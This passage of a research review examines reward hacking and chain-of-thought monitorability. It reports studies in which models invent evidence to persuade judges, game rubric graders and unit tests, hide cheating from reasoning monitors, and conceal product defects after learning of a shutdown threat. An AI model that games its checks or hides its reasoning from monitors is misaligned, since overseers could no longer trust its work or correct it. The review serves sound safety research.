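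The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model built either from people's judgements of similar arguments or from their general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because in a pilot study people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows percentages before and after training.

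| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

People approved the trained models' outputs more often in all three cases, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved. False approvals rose by up to 24.1 points on question answering and 18.3 points on programming. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

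Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding output that was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. So the imperfect reward seems to have caused the problem.

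The trained question-answering model had learned to argue better for wrong answers. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. The trained model kept its arguments consistent, hid its fallacies better and invented more convincing evidence. For a question about the funding of open-access journals, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, and the person judging it cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Because an argument for a wrong answer can be consistent, any grader that relies on consistency, as Xu and colleagues think reward models do, can end up rewarding wrong answers.

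The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people had to rely on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full test set and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the trained model's program passed every test written by the person judging it. The programming result is less surprising than the one for questions, because the researchers had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

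The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and the people worked under time limits without much help. They also judged whole answers, not steps, so the experiment did not directly test step-level supervision. Breaking an argument into steps might have exposed the invented statistics, or it might have given people more small claims to accept without checking. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether people who give more detailed feedback would be harder to fool. Later experiments with checklists come close to that question, but they used language models as judges.

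### Checklists for language models

Many tasks have no single right answer for a program to check, so some developers write a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria. The criteria for a medical question might include naming a drug's main side effects and telling the patient when to see a doctor. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is roughly their share of the total weight. Like step-level supervision, this replaces one overall judgement with many small ones that should be easier to get right.

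In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three more capable models judged the same answers but did not affect training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three panel models.

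| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | between 15% and 21% | between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, the panel judged that most of what the model appeared to learn late in training was wrong. The model's results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The same happens with the laxer grader in the made-up example, where the model improves and then gets worse while the grader's scores keep rising. With the strong grader, the share of wrong credits didn't grow, and the HealthBench results improved until the end.

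The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36 percent of the mistakes, the grader credited an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it credited something the answer didn't say. In 29 percent, it counted a mention of a related idea or the right general topic as the specific claim. Hurried human examiners also make these mistakes, all of which reward answers that are close enough to look right.

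Training with the strong grader solved only part of the problem. The panel compared the model's answers to medical questions before and after this training. Using the rubrics, the panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but when they judged overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

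Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are to blame. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model can therefore score well by adding material, and the answers did get longer, with more false claims. Accountable students in the dilution experiments also made more use of whatever information they had, but they weren't rewarded for each item they used.

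*Rubric Dropout* (2026) adds that many rubrics share criteria, so a single trick can work across them. A model that starts every answer with a neat bulleted summary will satisfy "well-organized" wherever it appears, whatever the summary contains. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. The panel consists of language models, which may share the graders' blind spots, though its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with each other. They ran each version of the training only once. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics to see whether answers improved. Rubrics also mostly concern what an answer says, and an answer could meet all of them without giving any reasoning.

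### Judging proofs

Mathematical proofs are a better test of whether a language model can judge reasoning, because in a proof the reasoning is the whole answer. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university-level exercises that ask for a proof of a false statement. Some models made up algebra to prove one of these statements, such as a convenient property that polynomials in two variables lack, according to any algebra textbook. Nearly every leading model used as a judge gave such a proof 0.9 out of 1.

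In another exercise, half of the statement was false, and some models gave a counterexample. Judges marked them down for not following instructions. One judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, gave such an answer 0.9, explaining that the student's insight was better than the question but the question probably expected a proof. So a counterexample and an invented proof could earn the same mark. The judges seem to have treated the question as a guide to what the examiner wanted, much as people adopt the views of a known audience. *QEDBENCH* presents these cases as especially worrying failures, so they don't show how often judges go wrong on ordinary exercises.

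Judges can grade proofs well when they have something to compare them with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave language models a correct proof and a marking scheme along with each attempt at an olympiad problem. Two of three cheap models agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions about as often as the best models did, at a quarter of the cost or much less. People had also passed 85.5 percent of the proofs that all three cheap models passed.

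This is encouraging, but human markers still judged roughly one in seven of the passed proofs bad. One of Grayzel's two good cheap judges was GPT-OSS-120B. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested the same model, among others, as a proof checker and rejected them all as either too inaccurate or biased in favour of certain models' writing. Grayzel's reference proofs may explain the difference. If so, graders are most reliable on problems where the developer already has the answer, and less reliable on new problems, where the developer needs them most.

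Nobody in these studies trained a model to please the judges. Experiments by Tiwari and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a judge's error rate can rise a lot once somebody does. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about reward models in general. Researchers usually test how well these models tell good solutions from bad ones, which may not predict how useful they are in training. Reward models can also perform worse on solutions in unfamiliar formats, which training on a grader's scores tends to produce.

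### Measuring acceptance rates during training

No experiment described so far measures how often a step grader accepts sound steps, and how often it accepts plausible but flawed ones, while a model trains on its scores. Comparing the two rates would show whether step-level supervision selects for soundness. The model should be able to solve about half of the problems at the start, so that there are sound solutions for the grader to reward. Researchers could train several copies of the model on step scores alone, several on results alone and several on both. At regular intervals, experts who don't see the scores would sort sampled solutions into sound, visibly flawed and plausibly flawed.

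The worry about step-level supervision is wrong for a given grader and kind of problem if the grader keeps accepting sound solutions more often than flawed ones that look plausible, and the share of sound solutions keeps rising. The worry is right if the grader starts accepting the flawed solutions more often during training, even if accuracy on the final answers is still improving. The sorting should also separate out correct but unusual solutions, because a grader that rejects those will push the model toward familiar methods without making its steps unsound.

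Detecting small differences would take a large sample. Researchers would need about 430 solutions of each kind at every interval, all sorted by experts, to tell an acceptance rate of 90 percent from one of 95 percent. This estimate uses the same calculation as for the decoy experiment proposed earlier.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers give a rubric grader a bias they have chosen and see whether a model learns to exploit it during training. This is an easier way to start because they don't need experts to discover the bias. Researchers could do the same with a step grader, for instance by making it score steps that begin with "clearly" slightly too high, and measure how large the bias has to be before a model learns to exploit it. But this can't show how many such biases real graders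 have.

Researchers need the experts for that, and experts don't always agree. Even on grade-school word problems, the raters in the study by Uesato and colleagues often disagreed about which steps were wrong. On harder mathematics, the disagreement could easily be larger than the difference between the two acceptance rates.

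## Whether grading changes what a model does or only what it writes

Lerner and Tetlock asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they are willing to say. Psychologists can't observe thoughts, so they have to test this indirectly. For example, Tetlock told some people that they would be held accountable only after they had read the evidence. He and his colleagues also had students write notes that the students believed couldn't be traced to them.

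Researchers can test this more directly in models. They can set a task where they know what counts as cheating, grade the model's reasoning during training, and separately measure how often the model cheats and how often its reasoning reveals the cheating. Cheating becomes rarer if grading changes what the model does, but if grading changes only what the model writes, the model keeps cheating and its reasoning stops showing it.

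### Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward

The monitor that reads a chain of thought is usually another language model. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that could earn reward by writing code that got past the tests without solving the problem. Monitors that could read the chain of thought were substantially better at detecting this than monitors that saw only the model's instructions or its output.

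When training lowers the reward each time the monitor objects, the model can keep misbehaving while its reasoning shows less of the misbehaviour, which researchers call obfuscation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises this finding by Baker and colleagues, and *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) describes it in much the same way.

The effect depends on how much of this training a model gets. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, short programming problems with two visible tests. They kept a third test hidden to catch programs that worked only for the first two. Before the experiment, they trained the model briefly on examples of cheating, so that it would try both cheating and real solutions. They then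 rewarded it for passing the visible tests and, separately, according to the verdict of a monitor that read its reasoning.

For roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, the model learned to cheat less. Then it learned to write reasoning that the monitor approved, and it went back to cheating. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have concluded that grading the reasoning had worked. These results are averages over three training runs, and three other models gave similar results on the same problems, so the pattern probably isn't a fluke. But all the models were small, and the researchers had taught them to cheat.

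The researchers also tried two other tasks. One used hard math problems with a faulty answer checker that accepted any negative number. In the other, the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language, and the checker tested only whether the translation followed the language's rules, so a meaningless statement could pass. In both, the monitor's verdict slowed the growth of cheating but didn't prevent it, and the monitor became less accurate.

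The researchers also had another language model score the reasoning after training, using two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it contains everything that leads to the answer. Both are scored from 0 to 4. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. The table shows coverage.

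| What the reward included | Programming | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| The task and the monitor's verdict | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The task, the verdict and a term for informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, coverage rose in programming and mathematics, but the monitor caught less cheating. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning was readable and thorough would have seen an improvement, even though the reasoning had become less useful for detecting cheating.

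The term in the last row measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The model writes $n$ solutions to the same problem, each with its own reasoning and answer. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives the answer from solution $i$ after writing the reasoning from solution $k$. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the score of solution $i$ is

$$\log \frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

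Suppose $n$ is 4, and an answer has probability 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The score would be 0 if the answer were equally likely whichever of the four the model had written.

With this term in the reward, the model stopped cheating on the programming problems and never started cheating on the mathematics problems, although the monitor's verdict was still part of the reward. It cheated much less on the translations but didn't stop. The term does grade the chain of thought, but it doesn't reward reasoning that merely looks honest.

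### When only the answer earns reward

On the mathematics and translation tasks, the monitor became much less accurate even when the reward ignored the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues call this obfuscation too, but I think there is a simpler explanation. The model could already write ordinary mathematical working before training, and training then rewarded a new kind of answer without rewarding any change in the working. The model's behaviour changed while its reasoning stayed much the same, so a monitor that read the reasoning had little to detect.

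According to Anwar and colleagues, *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* (Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn to obfuscate its chain of thought when developers supervise only its output, and that this obfuscation can appear on tasks outside its training. If so, developers who leave the chain of thought ungraded would still need to check it on tasks where they expect no problem.

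Rewarding short reasoning, which developers do to save money, can also remove information a monitor needs. Korbak and colleagues listed brevity among the qualities they would rather not score. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions with less reasoning. After 200 steps, its combined score for legibility and coverage on a harder set of science questions had fallen slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training that rewarded informative reasoning recovered more than half of the loss while keeping about 80 percent of the reduction in length.

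Training on results doesn't always make reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studied ordinary training on problems with checkable answers and argues that monitorability can improve without anyone aiming for it. The difference from Anwar and colleagues' result may come from the tasks. They planted flaws that let a model earn reward without solving the problem. Where no such shortcut exists, the model has to work out the answer, often in writing.

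### Reasoning that defends what training rewarded

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, in five settings and gave it instructions that conflicted with its training. In one setting, the reward favoured answers that complied with harmful requests. In the other four, the model advised people choosing between a safe and a risky option, or between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and the reward in each setting always favoured the same side. The only direct pressure on the chain of thought was a penalty for the wrong format.

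They then gave the trained model written principles, which they call a constitution, that contradicted its training. For instance, a model rewarded for recommending quick payoffs was now told to favour long-term benefit. The further training had gone, the less the model followed the principles and the more it reinterpreted them in its reasoning to fit its answer. In one case it recommended the quick payoff and dismissed the larger one by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

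Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion one already favours. To measure it, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples. The ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, which is good agreement, though a single researcher who knows the hypothesis isn't an ideal check.

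In the four settings about advice, the instructions told the model to state the answer it thought was right before going through the principles. Tetlock and colleagues found that students who marked a position before writing down their thoughts used more of those thoughts to defend it. Howe and Carroll tried a version that left out the instruction to answer first and just told the model to follow the principles. The model then complied more often on average, but compliance still fell during training in most settings. So stating an answer first explains at most part of the effect.

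The researchers also tested whether the justifications persuaded a monitor, using an untrained copy of the same small model. They showed it the principles and the final answer, once with the reasoning and once without, and counted the cases in which it spotted the violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings. But it leaves out any cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor correct a mistake, so it doesn't show that reading the reasoning made the monitor worse overall.

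When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the reasoning misled it in at most two of 60 cases, however long training had lasted. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition for people, that the audience should be reasonably well informed. Howe and Carroll aren't much reassured, because developers use small monitors to save time and money. A developer could have the small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one, but it wouldn't pass on the cases where it accepted the justification.

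Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is unfaithful when it misreports how the model reached its answer, but motivated reasoning could be an accurate record of a distorted process. In that case, training has changed both the process and the account of it. Their results don't show whether training changed the process or only the account, because they measured the quality of the written reasoning and not what went on inside the model.

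Their evidence is also limited because they ran each experiment once, on tests of about 60 questions, and every training example pushed in the same direction, which wouldn't happen with a real developer's data. The model also didn't need written reasoning for these tasks, and they wonder whether motivated reasoning would be rarer on problems that do require it.

### What graders saw by accident

Most of the experiments above used strong pressure on small models. Cases where developers accidentally graded reasoning provide some evidence about weak pressure on large ones. OpenAI tries not to grade reasoning, but it found that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training of several released models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but said it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

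Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted, reviewed OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. OpenAI's score for monitorability also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence reduced his concern by about 80 percent.

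The remaining concern is that grading could suppress rare statements without changing a model's monitorability score. This could happen if a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every thousand solutions whose reasoning the grader saw, and the grader marked down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 percent of solutions, so only 15 solutions in a million would be marked down this way. (Redwood's review gives 150 in a million, which seems to be a slip.) The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or other worrying things at about 3 percent.

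It is hard to say whether so little pressure matters, because the training runs are so large. Redwood's reviewer assumes that the effect of grading grows in proportion to the amount of training. On that assumption, if letting the grader see the reasoning shifts rewards by a ten-thousandth of their usual variation, a run of a billion solutions would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 solutions whose rewards depended entirely on the reasoning. That could exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. OpenAI tried several amounts of deliberate grading, nearly all larger than in the accidents, and none changed the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Rare admissions might respond differently.

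Anthropic made a larger mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the grading process had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their output, so training on the output shapes both.

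If he is right, protecting the chain of thought from graders removes only one source of change. Redwood's reviewer adds that developers train new models partly on what older models wrote, so a new model may inherit reasoning that an earlier mistake had already altered.

### A better-behaved model that is harder to read

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and said its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". Some of the tests told the model to evade the monitors, but *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI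 as also reporting a decrease on its standard evaluations.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The two findings are awkward to combine if the flags came from monitors that read the reasoning. The share of solutions that a monitor flags is roughly

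$$\text{flags} = \text{misbehaviour} \times \text{share of misbehaviour the monitor catches}$$

ignoring false alarms. Suppose the older model misbehaves in 2 percent of tasks and the monitor catches 80 percent of those cases. It flags 1.6 percent of tasks. If the newer model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40 percent, it flags 0.8 percent, which is half as many with no improvement in behaviour. These are invented figures. Flags based on what the model did, such as which files it deleted, would avoid the problem, and OpenAI also reports other tests in which Astra stayed within its limits more reliably than Sol.

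OpenAI names no cause for the decrease, so Astra isn't evidence that grading reasoning does damage. Fortune (2026) reported another possible factor, a design called a looped Transformer, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation before it has to write anything down. Fortune's experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, but they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

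### Putting the human experiments to models

Grading acts on a model after it writes, whereas an accountable person knows about the audience beforehand. To test this comparison more closely, researchers would have to tell a model about its audience before it writes and see what changes.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, which repeated four studies of political opinion on ten models. In one of the original studies, people read about an American energy law and gave their opinion of it. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinion answered much like people who were told nothing about justification.

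The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. For the seven models that gave enough answers in the energy study, Pate and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers rose and fell with people's across the study's 15 versions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.53, and only two were statistically significant. But the versions also differed in what they told people about the law and who supported it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of justification alone. Models also have no party to defend unless the researchers give them one.

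In another experiment, Haskins and colleagues (2026) used training documents to teach a model about its audience in advance, and Anwar and colleagues repeated this with GPT-OSS-120B. Invented documents first taught the model to conceal product defects from customers. Later documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found signs of concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody scored the reasoning.

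The model continued to deny defects, but its reasoning revealed less about why. In the repeated experiment, it denied the defect in 55.6 percent of the conversations that involved one, and the monitor caught 39.5 percent of these denials. This is the clearest parallel to a person who hears about an interview in advance, and the audience changed the model's account more than its behaviour. The result also means that training can hide reasoning even when no grader reads it, if the training text describes a grader.

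Telling a model how its reasoning earns reward can also change what it writes. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions with their reward for informative reasoning, and told some copies that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The share of solutions that repeated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent, but the score rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. A grader that rewarded reasoning just for containing the answer would have raised the score much more.

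None of these experiments gives a model a decoy, a middle option or irrelevant facts, so they don't show whether models share those biases or whether an audience strengthens them. A researcher could easily adapt Simonson's experiment by offering a model the two beers with and without a decoy, and saying in half of the prompts that a reviewer will judge the choice. If she can see the model's probabilities, she can read off how likely each choice is without recruiting hundreds of students. She could test dilution the same way, by asking the model to predict Robert's grades with and without the detail about his tennis.

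The researcher would need new products and new numbers, because models have probably read about the original experiments. A model might also take a sentence about a reviewer as a hint to give a longer or more conventional answer, just as some of Tetlock and Boettger's students may have used the irrelevant facts because they thought the researchers wanted them to. So she should also vary what the reviewer supposedly cares about.

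### Telling a changed process from a changed account

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so changing the chain of thought may also change what the model does. Researchers need a way to check whether the model's behavior has changed.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways reasoning can become more informative. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model reasons differently and so behaves differently. They took a model that had learned to cheat on the programming problems without showing it, and trained it further with the reward for informative reasoning and a limit on how far its answers could drift. The table compares the model before this training with the average of five runs after it.

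| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that were really correct | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other solutions that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Cheating that escaped the monitor fell from about 85 percent of all solutions to about 17 percent. To find out why, the researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's reasoning. Most of the gain came from the new reasoning. The old model wrote correct code when given that reasoning, and changing the version that wrote the code made little difference. Training had therefore changed the process, mostly by replacement. The remaining cheating was easier to detect, which suggests some revelation as well.

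Another way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer is to change the reasoning and see if the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the reasoning of three models, let them continue, and compared their answers with those from unaltered reasoning. As the title indicates, the reasoning did shape the answers, and the models didn't acknowledge this.

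In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) stopped a model at various points in its chain of thought, made it answer immediately, and recorded how often the answer earned the reward. A model that is solving a hard problem should rarely succeed until near the end of its reasoning, but one that uses a shortcut can succeed almost immediately, even if its full reasoning looks careful. In one mathematics test, this method scored close to 1 on a scale that combines catching cheating with avoiding false alarms, while a monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On programming, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1, respectively.

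A model that isn't cheating can still answer early if a problem is easy for it, so Wang and colleagues compare each result with how the model did before training, and they assume that it wasn't cheating then. Their method also depends on the shortcut being easier than the real task. It might detect the kind of motivated reasoning Howe and Carroll found, since the training had already made one answer likely, but an early answer wouldn't show whether the reasoning was a fair argument for it.

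When a monitor misses something, researchers also need to know whether the reasoning lacked the information or the monitor failed to use it. Anwar and colleagues prove a limit for an ideal monitor. If $\delta$ is the gain in its accuracy from reading the reasoning in addition to the question, then

$$\delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

where $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is how much the reasoning $Z$ adds to what the question $X$ already reveals about the behaviour $Y$. If it adds 0.02 units, no monitor can gain more than 20 percentage points. In Howe and Carroll's experiment the larger monitor was rarely misled by reasoning that misled the smaller one, so the smaller monitor's failures came from how it judged the material.

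Anthropic's accident could allow a similar comparison in a widely used model. A reader of Redwood Research's post quoted a passage saying the error affected only computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. If grading the reasoning changed it, the models should reveal less of their reasoning on those tasks than on programming, where the graders saw only the output. A lack of difference would be harder to interpret, because the effect might have spread to every task.

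## Which kinds of review favour sound reasoning

Developers who train or instruct a model can copy some of the conditions under which, according to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability helps people. They can also try to copy the stricter standard that people may apply when justifying a choice to themselves.

| What helps people | Closest equivalent for a model | Tested or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
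| An audience whose views they can't guess | Graders that change during training, or that the developer holds back | Partly tested |
| A demand that comes before they form a view | An instruction before the model starts | Tested as an instruction, with no clear equivalent in scoring |
| An audience that cares about accuracy | Reward for right answers as well as for approval | Tested |
| A well-informed audience | A stronger grader, or a person helped by another model | Tested |
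| An audience interested in how they decided | Scores for steps or plans | Tested |
| A legitimate audience | None that is clear | Conjecture |
| Having to convince themselves | A model that checks its own solution | Tested only in combination with other changes |

A developer could make the audience harder to learn by using several graders and picking one at random each time. Suppose one of five graders misses a certain flaw 90 percent of the time and the other four miss it 10 percent of the time. The flaw then passes 26 percent of the time on average, so it should lose out to sound solutions that pass 90 percent of the time. But a flaw that all five graders miss would do as well as before. Such shared blind spots may be common, since Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong graders made similar kinds of mistakes. Their held-back panel helped instead by measuring how far the model had drifted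 toward its grader.

An instruction, unlike a score, can come before the text. Researchers have tried this on models that reach right answers by invalid methods.

### Right answers from the wrong method

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model reaches the answer by a shortcut instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 percent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the figure matched, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87 percent) or thallium nitrate (77 percent), so it hadn't ruled them out.

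The Alibaba researchers collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of up to three other models judged whether each solution took a shortcut, without seeing the reference answer. The panel found shortcuts in 28.3 percent of solutions to competition problems and 37.4 percent of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. On easy textbook problems, the figure was 2.2 percent. These percentages include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among answers marked right, the share that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 percent for GPT-4.1, included as a deliberately weak comparison.

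Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the panel agreed with them about three quarters of the time. It missed 39 percent of the shortcuts that the specialists found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

But a shortcut can be sound. In the researchers' main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated that they were close to 200,162, searched nearby numbers, and found six primes that gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. The reasoning was still sound, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves the answer. The figures therefore include both unsound reasoning and sound reasoning of an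 unapproved kind, and don't show how much there is of each.

Ren and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on final answers causes the shortcuts. That reward always favours guessing and checking over giving up, and it gives an answer the model searched for as much credit as one it derived. They don't claim causality, and they call a controlled training experiment the natural next step. Their comparison of model versions doesn't settle the question. On a common set of problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 50.3 to 20.4 percent over three versions of Claude Opus, then rose to 35.2 percent in the next, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how the training of those versions differed.

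### Telling the model in advance

Ren and colleagues also gave three of the models stricter instructions before they started. In one, they told the model that a grader would judge how it obtained the answer and give no credit for a lucky guess, which is close to telling a person that they will face process accountability. In the other, they asked the model to name the principle that the problem tests and the derivation it planned, solve the problem only that way, and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. This combines an early demand with self-checking. Both instructions allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives percentages of the 1,008 attempts under each instruction.

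| | Ordinary instruction | Told that the method counts | Plan first, then mark own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 41.5 | 39.8 | 33.3 |
| Right answer without a shortcut | 34.7 | 35.1 | 31.3 |
| Shortcut, whether or not the answer was right | 22.3 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Gave up | 0.0 | 13.1 | 22.5 |

When the models were told that the method counted, the number of shortcuts fell by nearly half, and the number of sound solutions barely changed. In most cases where the models gave up a shortcut, they admitted that they couldn't solve the problem, which is still useful to someone who has to rely on the answers. On mathematics competition problems, which are easier, a third instruction raised the share of sound right answers from 51.9 to 56.2 percent, so some models may have been able to derive an answer that they would otherwise have guessed.

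The strictest instruction reduced the number of right answers more, by 8.2 points. Of these, 4.8 points had come from shortcuts and 3.4 points were answers that the panel would have accepted as sound. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning first from that of marking one's own steps. There is a little evidence that models judge their own work more gently. When GPT-5.2 acted as a judge, it flagged 35.3 percent of its own solutions and 41.9 percent of other models' solutions, although in the main results it took more shortcuts than most of the others.

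Some of the fall in shortcuts may also come from models hiding them better, since a model that knows its method will be judged has a reason to claim work it hasn't done. Ren and colleagues found that an earlier version of their judge tended to check whether a solution looked like a derivation, while the specialists checked whether the model had done the work. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number is $23^2 \times 1867$.

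To see whether checking steps would catch shortcuts, the researchers ran a step checker on 226 solutions with right answers. It passed 14.7 percent of the solutions with shortcuts and only 47 percent of the honest ones. Ren and colleagues conclude that checking steps is no substitute for judging the whole method, since a flawless numerical search contains no wrong step. But a developer could still use the checker in training to select for honest solutions, because it passed them about three times as often as shortcuts. This might work only until the model learned which shortcuts the checker accepts. Nobody has tested this by training a model on the checker's scores.

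### Steps that a program can prove

In formal proof checking, a model writes its reasoning in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, so a step can't pass just because it looks right.

The solution that crossed out the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 would fail a formal checker. The checker would accept that 16/64 equals 1/4, which is true and easy to prove, but it wouldn't accept crossing out matching digits as the reason. The model would have to divide the top and bottom by 16 or find another valid argument. With a formal checker, a model also couldn't reach the impossible range $5 \le x \le -5$ unless its earlier statements already contradicted each other. In the example from Song and colleagues, a step grader gave that range a score of 0.973.

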